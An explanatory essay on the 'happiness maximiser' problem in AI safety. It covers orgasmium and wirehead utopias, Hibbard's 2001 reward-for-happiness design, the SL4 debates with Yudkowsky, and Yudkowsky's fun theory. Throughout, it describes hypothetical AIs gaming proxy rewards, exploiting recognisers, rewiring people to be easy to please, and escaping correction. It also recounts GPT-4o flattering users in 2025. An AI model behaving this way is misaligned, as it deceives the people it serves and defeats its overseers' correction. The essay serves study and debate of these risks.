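# Orgasmium and wirehead utopias: what could go wrong if an AI were told to maximise happiness

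## What orgasmium is, and why a happiness maximiser might make it

Orgasmium is a hypothetical kind of matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible and do nothing else. The idea is used mostly in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause great harm and how to prevent it, as a warning about a goal that sounds kind. If people told a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, to maximise happiness, it might convert everything within its reach into orgasmium, including people. In a milder version, the machine keeps people alive with the pleasure centres of their brains permanently switched on.

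One could have two quite different complaints about such a machine. Perhaps it maximised the wrong thing, some outward sign of happiness that comes apart from the feeling. Or perhaps it maximised exactly the right feeling, and the trouble is that a universe of pleasure and nothing else strikes many people as a terrible waste. (Some philosophers think it would be about as good as a universe can get.)

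### Names and background

The discussion site LessWrong defines orgasmium as "a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness" in constant bliss. Hedonium is a politer name for the same substance, usually preferred by people who defend the idea. That word comes from a 2012 essay by the researcher Carl Shulman, according to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry. Orgasmium is the older term, and editors of the LessWrong wiki were arguing over its definition by January 2011. One of them wanted to keep it separate from utilitronium, which is matter arranged to produce as much as possible of whatever a given theory counts as good. The two are the same only if the theory counts pleasure as the good. If it counts satisfied preferences instead, utilitronium is whatever satisfies the most preferences, and it need not feel anything. Usage is loose, though, and Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves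 vs. Gradients of Bliss* uses "utilitronium" for matter and energy optimised for raw bliss. Filling all reachable space with copies of one such arrangement is called tiling.

Ethical hedonism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry defines it, holds that something has value for its own sake if and only if it is an instance of pleasure, and disvalue if and only if it is an instance of pain or displeasure. On this view, friendship and knowledge matter only through the pleasure they contain or bring. Pleasure here includes contentment, love, relief and tranquillity, so the bliss of orgasmium need not be sexual, despite the name. Hedonistic utilitarians add that we should aim for the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, no matter who feels it.

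The best-known challenge to hedonism is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. Neuropsychologists offer to float you in a tank with electrodes in your brain and give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Once inside, you will believe it is all happening. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life, for three reasons. They want to actually write the novel, not just feel as if they are writing it. They also care about what they are like, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans have made. In 1989 he added that few parents would wish on their children a life of great satisfaction built on deceptions the children never discover.

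Unlike Nozick's machine, which supplies a whole imagined life, some real devices have supplied only pleasure. In the early 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and let them stimulate themselves by pressing a lever, which the rats did over and over. The psychiatrist Robert Heath later gave buttons to human patients. One of them, known as B-19, whom Heath was trying to cure of depression and of being gay, pressed his some 1,500 times in a three-hour session, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in a 1969 novella for people addicted to a pleasure implant, who tend to die because they neglect everything else. Wireheading here means producing pleasure by stimulating a brain directly, though AI researchers also use the word for a machine that seizes control of its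 own reward signal.

Olds thought the rats pressed because the current felt good. Later work, which *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* summarises, suggests that such stimulation may drive "wanting", the urge to get a reward, without much "liking", the pleasure of having it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge (2018) writes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that under some conditions people addicted to cocaine will work for doses too small for them to feel. B-19 is harder to classify. Heath reported that the current gave him feelings of pleasure and warmth, while Berridge, speaking to the BBC for *The science of addiction*, described strong sexual arousal, which could involve a lot of wanting. An AI that measured happiness by button presses might therefore produce a world full of frantic craving but with little pleasure.

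### The resource argument

Why would a machine that could make people happy replace them instead? The clearest answer comes from Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a book chapter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce any consistent set of moral principles, exactly as stated, throughout the universe. Give it hedonistic utilitarianism and it gathers all available resources and tiles the universe with copies of "the smallest possible mind", each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience possible. The genie stands in for a superintelligent AI. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

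1. The AI's goal is a quantity, the total amount of pleasure.
2. The AI has a limited amount of matter and energy, so whatever it spends on one thing it cannot spend on another.
3. Ordinary human life spends most of both on things other than feeling pleasure.
4. So the highest score comes from finding the smallest system that feels pleasure and copying it everywhere.

Brain research gives the third step some support. According to the Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting*, sweetness reaches the brain as a mere sensation, and certain "hedonic hotspots" then add the pleasure. The rest of the brain is busy with other tasks, such as seeing, walking and remembering. There is also a body to feed, and all the farms and houses that support it. These are all of some use to a hedonist, since a good dinner does cause pleasure, but they are a very indirect way to activate a hotspot.

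For the fourth step, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what an efficient AI would leave out, in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) reproduced on the quotation page *Hedonium*. It might simulate only reward circuitry and drop memory, sensory perception, language and executive function (planning and self-control). It might simulate that circuitry without the details of individual neurons. It might look up the results of common computations in a table instead of rerunning them, or let many minds share most of their machinery. The AI could do all of this as long as the result still met its definition of pleasure.

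A little algebra shows what the AI is really optimising. Say a system feels *p* units of pleasure at any moment and runs on *w* watts, and the AI has *E* watts to spend. It can run *E*/*w* copies, so total pleasure is *E* × *p*/*w*. Given a fixed supply of power, the only thing left to improve is *p*/*w*, the pleasure per watt. (Energy is not the only possible bottleneck. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) defines hedonium by pleasure per kilogram and second, and the same reasoning applies.)

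The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026). Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person in perfect bliss feels 1 unit of pleasure, and that a bare pleasure circuit feels the same amount but needs only 0.2 watts. The power for one brain would then run 100 circuits and produce 100 times as much pleasure. The brains of eight billion people use about 160 gigawatts, enough for 800 billion circuits. Most people are not in perfect bliss, and if an ordinary moment is worth 0.1 units, also an invented figure, the circuits would produce 1,000 times as much pleasure for the same power.

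At 0.2 watts, the circuit would produce more pleasure per watt than a blissful person if it felt more than a hundredth as much. Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, observes that the best hardware for a hedonistic utilitarian produces the largest *sum* of pleasure, which could come from a vast number of mild pleasures. Hedonium might therefore feel only faint pleasure, rather than the supreme ecstasy usually imagined.

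The AI probably couldn't get all of the same savings by running whole human minds on better hardware. Wang describes a simulation study by Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo, who estimate the physical minimum for the brain's information processing at about 2.37 watts. If that is right, perfect hardware running everything a human brain computes would reduce power use by a factor of about eight. To reach the example's hundredfold saving, the AI would have to cut faculties to save another factor of twelve.

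### Changing the goal to an average

Copying the circuit helps only because the goal is total pleasure. If the programmers instead asked for the highest *average* pleasure among the people who exist today, more circuits would add nothing, because they are not among those people. The programmers would also count anyone who dies as zero from then on, so that the AI could not raise the average by killing miserable people.

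Direct stimulation could still raise the score a great deal. If the average person is at 0.1 units and electrodes would bring everyone to 1, stimulation multiplies the score by ten, and better schools or a cure for cancer seem unlikely to match that. Muehlhauser and Helm also describe an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure. It could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to add the greatest possible pleasure to every human sensation. Or it could rebuild people's brains so that one easily arranged experience, "such as lying immobile on the ground", gives them all the pleasure they can feel. Bostrom gives a similar example with the goal "make us happy". In John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the AI implants electrodes in our pleasure centres and keeps them on a permanent "bliss loop".

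### Smiley faces, wireheads and orgasmium

People often run together three endings to the story of the happiness maximiser, and they fail in different ways, if they fail at all.

A happiness maximiser could create a universe in which nobody feels anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most influential writers on AI risk, recounts in *Happiness maximizer* an early suggestion to train an AI to recognise smiling faces and treat them as its reward. The idea goes back to Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to reward machines for human happiness. An essay in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) describes how this could go wrong. At first the AI makes living people smile, and the method seems to work. Once it is clever enough to invent molecular nanotechnology, it tiles the universe with microscopic smiley faces. The smile was a proxy, a measurable sign used in place of what people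 wanted, and the AI satisfied the proxy perfectly. A hedonist would be as horrified as anyone, since that universe contains no pleasure.

In a wirehead utopia, people survive in permanent bliss. If the pleasure is real, a hedonist who cares about those particular people has no grounds for objecting. One who wants the greatest total pleasure might object that the 20 watts each person's brain uses could produce more pleasure elsewhere. The stronger objections have to come from outside hedonism. For instance, Nozick's three reasons for refusing his experience machine apply with more force here, because a wirehead lacks even the *experience* of writing a novel, which his machine would provide.

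Orgasmium goes further and replaces the people. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* argues that human brains are far from the best arrangement for producing pleasure, so a machine acting on hedonistic utilitarianism would kill us all. A hedonist counts the pleasure we would have had as a loss, but the orgasmium would produce many times more. By the standard of total pleasure, this is the best outcome physics allows. Anyone who calls it a catastrophe must hold that something besides pleasure matters, as Yudkowsky does in arguing that human values are complex.

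In practice, it may be hard to tell whether an AI has made orgasmium or something that feels nothing. Muehlhauser and Helm also consider an AI that defines pleasure as anything that works as a reward signal, in a brain or in software. It could tile its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its signal to the highest number it can hold. The result is orgasmium only if those signals feel good. Otherwise, it contains no more pleasure than a universe full of smiley faces. A wirehead utopia could fail the hedonist in the same way if its electrodes produced wanting without liking.

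### What the argument takes for granted

Muehlhauser and Helm name two of the assumptions themselves. One is literalness. The AI pursues its goal as specified, without the common sense that would make a person say "obviously not like that", because common sense is a set of human psychological adaptations that an artificial mind may lack. The AI also maximises, so it never decides that it has made enough pleasure and turns to something else. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that took "make people happy" as a decent listener would. Muehlhauser and Helm say nobody can predict exactly what a literal maximiser would do, only that unintended consequences seem likely.

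The other is power. The AI needs to be able to rearrange matter on a huge scale, and to be far enough ahead that nobody can stop it. How much power it needs depends on the outcome. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) describes a version in which the AI destroys all life on earth and runs fast computer simulations of happy thoughts, which would require control of the planet and a lot of computers. Wireheading would require control of people and a technology that existed in crude form in the 1950s.

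The assumption most open to doubt is that a very simple system can feel pleasure. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can fare well or badly, divides theories of pleasure into two kinds. On phenomenal theories, pleasure is a matter of how an experience feels, and a tiny system might have that feeling, provided it can feel anything. On attitudinal theories, a sensation is pleasant because its subject is pleased to be having it. This requires both a sensation and an attitude towards it, and a bare reward circuit doesn't obviously have both. The philosopher Ben Bramble, whom the paper cites, notes that most philosophers of wellbeing favour attitudinal theories. Neuroscience raises a related worry. If pleasure is something the brain adds to a sensation, the smallest happy mind may need at least one sensation as well as a hotspot. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* contrasts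 the "bolt-on" view, on which all pleasures share one or more circuits, with a "dissimilarity" view, on which they don't. The evidence so far favours the bolt-on view, which supports the argument that a happiness maximiser might make orgasmium. But even on the dissimilarity view, an AI could choose whichever pleasure takes the fewest resources to produce and copy that.

These doubts suggest the tile would have to be bigger, but the AI could still have reason to replace people with tiles. If the smallest system that can feel 1 unit of pleasure needed 10 watts instead of 0.2, the AI could still run two of them on the power used by one human brain. The fourth step would fail outright only if pleasure depended on nearly everything a human brain does. Even then, the AI's best option would be to make blissful human-sized minds, whose lives would be very different from ordinary life.

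Knutsson also has a more basic doubt, which is that the calculation assumes pleasure comes in units that can be added up and divided by watts, and he thinks nobody has explained what such a unit would be. Similarly, it may be meaningless to ask whether a joule produces more fear or more pride without a unit for each. One candidate for a unit of pleasure in the academic literature is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure that a subject can detect. But Knutsson points out that a machine that produced as many of these as possible might seem to us to be exploiting the measure, not enjoying itself more than a human does.

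## Hibbard's happiness proposal and the argument on SL4, from 2001

The smiley-face story began as a criticism of a real proposal. Bill Hibbard, who worked on visualising scientific data at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that these machines must love all humans. He rejected the best-known alternative, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm people, because he thought laws were always ambiguous and pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He thought it would be safer to shape the machine's motives.

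### The 2001 design

Hibbard relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and comes to repeat whatever earns it a reward. The design goes like this:

1. Engineers train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. They hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as an innate emotion, so that happy people are rewarding and unhappy people are the opposite.
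3. The intelligent machines learn to predict future happiness, and the predictions count as reward too. Predictions of health and wealth could also count.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. He therefore took as his model a mother, who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He also wanted the machines to have no values in their own interest. One of his suggestions, which looks different today than it did in 2001, was to reward the machine when people want to be with it, so that it would try to attract our company without forcing itself on us.

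Yudkowsky later explained that he had singled Hibbard out because the passage appeared in "a peer-reviewed AI journal". In fact, it appeared in *Computer Graphics*, in a piece that Hibbard calls a column. In *Goodbye*, his farewell to that column, Hibbard (2003) describes writing it himself and inviting guests to contribute. He repeated the idea in a 2004 symposium paper and a 2008 journal article, so Yudkowsky wasn't attacking a passing remark, but the version usually quoted is an informal sketch.

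### Bliss drugs and mannequins, 2003

The argument reached SL4, a mailing list on superintelligence and its risks, in May 2003, when Hibbard attacked the safety guidelines of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). His main complaint was political. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful AIs and build their own values into them, unless a public movement stopped them. The guidelines left words like "good" and "mistaken" undefined, and he thought powerful organisations would define them to suit themselves. He wanted a goal that outsiders could check, and human happiness seemed to be one.

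Durant Schoon (2003), another list member, worried that an AI that took such a goal literally might invade everyone with "bliss-bots" that tamper with serotonin. Hibbard (2003) replied two days later that brain chemicals make people happy only in the short term, and that an intelligent AI would learn this. Schoon had also asked why simple values about happiness should grow into richer ones, and do so in the right way. Hibbard said this growth was the same as creating subgoals.

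I suspect few readers of the list noticed how much that concedes.

A subgoal matters only while it serves the main goal. If an AI values your friendships because friends make you smile, it has no reason to protect them once it finds an easier way to make you smile.

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard (2003) proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed, tentatively 10¹⁵ operations per second, must have "human happiness" as its only initial source of reward. Experts in human behaviour would train an algorithm to measure happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied the same day that an AI could satisfy this goal with "euphoride", an imagined bliss drug, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. He said the AI would appear to work until it had the power to replace people, and by then it would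 be too late.

Hibbard (2003) thought this described a crude reflex rather than an intelligent mind. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world, which would connect happiness with a loving family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. A baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and these simple values grow into a rich set of values about her as it learns. Hibbard himself valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

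The example doesn't establish much about AI. Hibbard presumably cared about his wife as well as about the sound, and an AI whose only reward is the sound would lack whatever makes the tape recorder repugnant to him. It would use its model of the world to predict both that families make people happy and that recordings make the right noise. Hibbard made a better point in the same message, that Yudkowsky's objection applies to *any* goal defined by something observable. If so, the objection can't show that happiness is an especially bad choice, and refusing to define the goal wouldn't solve the problem.

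The messages quoted here refer to euphoride, mannequins and bliss-bots, not orgasmium. It is unclear who coined "orgasmium" or when. LessWrong's *Hedonium* entry was originally titled "Orgasmium".

### Telling things apart and classifying them, 2006

In June 2006 Yudkowsky asked SL4 for comments on a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom was editing. In the draft he quoted Hibbard's 2001 design and asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that smiley faces would certainly not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human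 face.

Yudkowsky's draft had introduced the problem with a story about the US Army, which he tells at length in *Magical Categories* (2008). In the story, researchers train a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it correctly sorts another 100 photos that they had kept back. The Pentagon tries it and finds it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky says he never found an original source and the story may not be true, so it can illustrate the problem but is not evidence of it.

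Hibbard protested that he had never proposed using that sort of network. Yudkowsky (2006) replied that more computing power wouldn't have helped, because the photos fitted "tank" and "cloudy" equally well and didn't show which one the Army wanted.

Yudkowsky (2006) then gave the clearest version of his argument, in a message of 12 June. In his example, an AI's training data contain three human smiles, labelled "plus", and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled "minus". Later, as a superintelligence, it encounters 18 new things, including two human smiles, three molecular smiley faces, some galaxies and some nanofactories. The rule "only human smiles are plus" and the rule "anything smile-shaped is plus" both fit all fifteen training examples, but they give the molecular smiley faces different labels.

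The AI can easily tell a smiley face from a human smile, since a pixel-by-pixel comparison shows that the images differ. But classifying them as we would like requires information that the new images don't contain. That information has to come from the training labels and the way the AI generalises from them. An AI could therefore be capable enough to run the galaxy, recognise that smiley faces aren't people, and still classify both as positive.

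Labels alone don't determine how to classify an unlabelled image. Two pixels, each black or white, can form four images, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort those images into plus and minus. Labelling three of them leaves two possible sortings, which disagree about the fourth. *Magical Categories* makes the same calculation for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, which have 65,536 pixels each. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images, so the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Each label halves the number of sortings that remain, so even a billion labels would leave that exponent almost unchanged. For any image outside the training data, exactly half of the remaining sortings put it in plus. A learner can generalise beyond its labels only because it favours some sortings over others, which is called inductive bias.

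This calculation proves that data alone can't guarantee the right answer, but a real learner may still find it. The same calculation applies to recognising cats, which neural networks do well. The outcome depends on whether the machine's inductive bias resembles ours.

Hibbard (2006) accepted Yudkowsky's wording, that the AI should "classify in the same way humans do", and argued that it would. He pointed out that humans mostly agree on classifications, which is how we understand each other. An AI rewarded for classifying things as humans do would learn the consensus, which is very clear that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He also thought that human brains were reinforcement learners, so a superintelligent reinforcement learner should be able to do what they do.

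This seems largely right for ordinary cases. Trainers who are worried about smiley faces can include some and label them "minus". The consensus helps less with cases nobody has considered. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman whom doctors kept alive with severe brain damage. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach an AI whether ending her life support would be murder, because the Greeks never faced the question. A superintelligence with new technology could produce many such cases.

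### Hibbard's revisions and the pleasure-centre objection

By 2006 Hibbard no longer wanted to hard-wire the recogniser. His 2004 paper described two parallel learning processes. One keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognises. The other learns how to act, and its reward is the happiness that the first process recognises. What the AI recognises as happiness could therefore change if people changed.

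Having people approve the AI's classifications improves on a frozen recogniser, which could never correct its mistakes. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because an AI could also counterfeit agreement, and he imagined molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" The approval also has to come from whoever the AI already classifies as people, so an early mistake about who counts could lead the AI to seek approval from the wrong group and never correct the mistake.

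Hibbard also asked his critics to attack a stronger version of his proposal. Hibbard (2006), in an exchange of 8 June, repeats the six conditions he had set:

1. The AI recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning this as humans evolve.
2. It counts the dead as maximally unhappy.
3. It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to increase or reduce their number.
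4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
5. It models what makes each person happy in the long term.
6. It models how people's interactions affect each person's happiness.

Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That seems unfair, since the conditions about death and numbers address real reasons the AI would have to kill miserable people and mass-produce pleasure circuits. But averaging alone wouldn't stop the AI from adding people. If eight billion people each have 0.1 units of happiness and the AI adds eight billion more with 1 unit each, the average rises to 0.55. The programmers would have to specify in advance whose happiness counts.

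Robin Lee Powell, another member of SL4, pointed out that the six conditions don't stop the AI from locating everyone's pleasure centres and leaving them switched on. Hibbard answered that the AI should aim for "long-term life satisfaction", not immediate pleasure. He drew on psychologists' distinction between hedonic wellbeing (pleasure) and eudaimonic wellbeing (living well). Powell replied that permanently activated pleasure centres *are* long-term satisfaction, and that if they weren't, the AI could activate the "satisfaction centers" instead.

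Hibbard replied that most people wouldn't recognise a wirehead as having a satisfying life. He said we see satisfying lives in people who are active, love someone, and have meaningful work and curious conversations, and that the AI would share our view. He asked why an AI that recognised happiness as well as Powell did would do something Powell could see people would hate. "Because *I* care about what people say they want," said Powell, whereas the AI cared only about making them happy. Hibbard thought that what people say is part of how they express happiness, so the AI would care about that too.

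I think Hibbard wins on the simplest version of the objection.

A wirehead lying on the floor scores badly if the measure includes work, love and conversation. But the target is then a whole way of living, and pleasure is only one part of it. Powell's remark about satisfaction centres also still applies. An AI could leave people their jobs and marriages and alter their brains so that any job and any marriage satisfied them completely. If it then asked whether they were happy, they would sincerely say yes, and continual relearning would record their approval.

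### The error Hibbard admitted

Six years later Hibbard accepted something very close to this. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) wrote that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans to make their long-term life satisfaction easier to achieve. He described this as an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning, which Marcus Hutter had described in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in a later paper. He replaced his proposal with a new one from 2012. He still rejected the claim about smiley faces, but said that his admission made it moot.

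The objection is moot as a reason to reject the 2001 design, which by then had no defender, but the underlying argument about classification still applies to any goal that an AI learns from examples. Hibbard had already said in 2006 that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 design. The two errors are also independent. Modifying humans would be a problem even if the AI classified every satisfied and dissatisfied person as we do, because the modified people really would be satisfied.

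*Magical Categories* makes a similar point about smiles. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI learns a concept that covers exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles, then wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts copying them. Hibbard's later measures would rule that out, since a permanent smile doesn't make a life satisfying, but they wouldn't stop the AI from redesigning people to be easy to please.

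### Do modern networks settle the argument?

Yudkowsky used the name "Friendly AI" for a superintelligence whose goals make its effects good for people. In 2008 he said the real problem of Friendly AI was communication. Programmers had to convey the boundaries of categories like "good", and he thought no set of labelled examples could do that. He mocked the idea that a network could learn to play chess simply by being trained on winning and losing moves.

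A neural network has since done far more in Go than the joke implied. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used a network that had learned to judge positions by predicting the winner. A version that relied on this network alone to judge positions beat every other Go program of its day, though it still searched through possible moves. Language models have also learned fuzzy human concepts very well. A current chatbot can explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person, and would probably do a decent job on the Schiavo case. Inductive bias has turned out to be a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2008.

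The usual reply is that knowing what people mean by happiness is different from pursuing it. Yudkowsky made this point to Hibbard in 2006. He argued that the AI *is* the code, so it doesn't get to check the code beforehand and return it if the goal looks wrong. A superintelligence might understand exactly what its programmers intended and still act on the goal they gave it.

This reply alone doesn't answer Hibbard, who never expected an AI to adopt human values merely because it understood them. He wanted to train a happiness recogniser first and use its output as the reward, so that the concept of happiness would be built into the AI's goals. Better networks make that plan more promising than it was in 2001.

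They don't guarantee that a recogniser will stay accurate while something much more intelligent searches for ways to score highly on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it wrongly classifies one in every million possible arrangements of matter as very happy. Someone who tests it on a few thousand ordinary scenes will probably never find a mistake. An AI that considers a billion arrangements will find about a thousand, and if any of them scores higher than real happiness, the AI will choose it. Continual relearning could remove such mistakes, provided people discover them in time and the AI allows the correction. It is still an open question whether recognisers can improve fast enough to keep up with the systems they supervise, and neither side of the SL4 argument had a way to answer it.

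Companies train chatbots partly on human approval, which resembles Hibbard's plan, and a much milder version of the problem occurred in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company's explanation, says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Small-scale trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

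The case is decent evidence that answers can win people's approval without being good for them, even when the system giving the answers could have explained what is wrong with flattery. It also makes Hibbard's idea of rewarding machines for attracting our company look riskier than it did in 2001. But it is weak evidence about happiness maximisers. The ratings measured whether people liked an answer, not whether they were happy, and they were one signal among several. The model also didn't resist correction, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario depends on an AI that nobody can correct. And Hibbard could fairly say that a thumbs-up is the sort of short-term signal he had wanted to replace with long-term life satisfaction. However, a company that tried to use his measure might have to wait years to learn whether an update had made anyone's life better.

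## Yudkowsky's case that happiness is not the only value, from 2002

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued mostly about whether a machine could measure happiness without being fooled. Even if it could, Yudkowsky would have refused to build Hibbard's AI, because he thought happiness was only one of the things that make a future worth having. He had started working on that claim about sixteen months before the two clashed on SL4.

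### An endless supply of puzzles, 2002

In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), a page on his website, Yudkowsky asked whether "blissing out" your pleasure centre is the highest form of existence. The worry was that an immortal and very intelligent mind might run out of things worth doing, and then permanent bliss would look like the sensible choice. He tried to describe one kind of fun that never runs out, since one would be enough to answer the worry.

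Yudkowsky's candidate was solving new problems complicated enough to break down into smaller ones. Working out how to solve your first Rubik's Cube is hard and absorbing. Solving another is merely relaxing, and to get more real fun out of the cube you have to invent a new game, such as having someone scramble it with a few turns and then reversing exactly those turns. A smarter mind would tire of cubes sooner, but it would also understand problems that we can't. Puzzles that could occupy an ape for years bore us, yet we have more ways of having fun than apes do. Yudkowsky guessed that the supply of fun grows exponentially with intelligence, but admitted he didn't have the mathematics to show it.

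He also wanted the pleasure to stay tied to the activity, with small rewards for each step rather than one burst at the end. He called simply switching on the pleasure centre "the least enlightened course of all".

Yudkowsky calls some kinds of fun "philosophically acceptable" and others not, but he never really explains why, and his case against bliss rests mostly on that phrase. A hedonist could agree with everything he says about Rubik's Cubes and still ask what the cube adds if the electrode feels better. He does answer someone who would choose bliss only because they expected everything else to run out.

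### Greg Stock's pills, 2007

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that happiness is not the only value. He had met the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them, and both men were surprised by the other's attitude.

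Yudkowsky argues against the idea that all human values reduce to happiness, whether one's own or other people's. (An unselfish person could hold this view and spend their life making strangers happy.) He grants that happiness is involved in most of what we do, and that moralists have often gone wrong by caring about something else, as with laws against oral sex. But if he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, the relief needn't be his only reason, or even his main one. All value reduces to happiness only if happiness is the *only* result that anyone cares about for its own sake, so one exception is enough to refute the idea.

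The pills are supposed to be the exception, because they keep the joy and remove the discovery. Yudkowsky also tries removing the joy, by imagining a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever sees them, and decides he wouldn't value it at all. So he doesn't think art or knowledge has value apart from people. In his view, full value requires both a real discovery and someone to enjoy it, and orgasmium provides only the enjoyment.

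Yudkowsky extends this beyond science with two more cases. He would be disturbed if people retreated into holodecks, the perfect simulated worlds of *Star Trek*, and fell in love with characters who had no minds. He wouldn't enter one even if he could take a pill to forget that it was fake. He also cares whether people reach a good outcome through their own efforts or are secretly steered to it, even if they could never tell the difference. This matters because a superintelligence might be able to steer everyone's future without anybody noticing.

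Yudkowsky's argument is hard to fault as an account of his own values, but it shows much less about other people's. Stock, for example, apparently saw no reason to refuse the pills. Hedonism is also a theory of what is good and doesn't predict that people will choose pleasure, so a hedonist can accept that Yudkowsky values discovery for its own sake and still say he is mistaken to do so.

One commenter raised a different objection, that happiness still underlies Yudkowsky's other values. The commenter would explain why he values discovery when other people don't by saying "it must make him happy to value that", but conceded that this makes happiness the final value by definition and not by evidence. The holodeck case also weakens the objection. If Yudkowsky stayed out only because knowing the truth would make him miserable, the forgetting pill should change his mind, and it doesn't. Perhaps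 the thought of taking the pill makes him unhappy *now*, but a happiness maximiser would still put him in the holodeck, because centuries of simulated joy would outweigh a moment of dismay.

### From pills to AI, 2008

Yudkowsky applied the argument to AI in *Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness* (2008). A qualitative strategy is an attempt to make an AI safe by giving it a goal that sounds good in words, such as making everybody happy. He asked whether humanity would best fulfil its potential if everyone were wired for maximum happiness, or replaced with "orgasmium gloop". (So "orgasmium" was in use by August 2008, more than two years before the LessWrong wiki's editors argued over it.) He wrote that we should want an AI to serve all of humans' values, just as we would want it to serve all humans.

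One reader asked, "Why not just bite the bullet and say yes?" The gloop example offers no answer to someone who doesn't already find gloop repellent.

Yudkowsky also asked whether people would have counted the happiness of cocaine as happiness if the question had come up in some other context. People who insist that drugged bliss isn't *real* happiness may be making a point about how it feels. More often, they are using "happiness" to include other things they value, such as achievement or contact with the world, as Hibbard did with "long-term life satisfaction". An AI that took happiness to mean pleasure would ignore those other values.

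### The table-leg carver

Between December 2008 and January 2009 Yudkowsky wrote the Fun Theory sequence, a series of posts on what a future worth wanting would be like. One post, *Complex Novelty*, begins with Peer, a character from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who is a human mind running on a computer. Peer has written over three hundred comic operas and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. He now carves table legs, has finished 162,329 of them, and has modified himself to find this completely satisfying. Yudkowsky found the passage "utterly horrifying". He wrote that if you are going to edit yourself to love table legs, you might as well be a "limbless eyeless blob having fantastic orgasms".

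Peer suffers no pain and isn't bored, and a hedonist would struggle to find fault with his life. Yudkowsky objects that Peer learns nothing from the latest table leg that he didn't learn from the others, and that a mind that changes so little is barely experiencing time.

Yudkowsky then returns to whether a mind could run out of better things to do. Learning "uses up fun", because nobody can have the same insight twice. But it also makes harder problems approachable. For example, someone who has solved a Rubik's Cube will find it easier to invent group theory. The fun problems are the ones between trivial and impossible, and he argues that there are plenty of them, even if they are a tiny share of all problems. If a mind can represent problems up to *N* bits long, the number of possible problems grows as 2 to the power *N*. Even if the number of fun ones grew only as *N* squared, he thinks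 there would still be far more than anyone could get through before outgrowing that level of intelligence.

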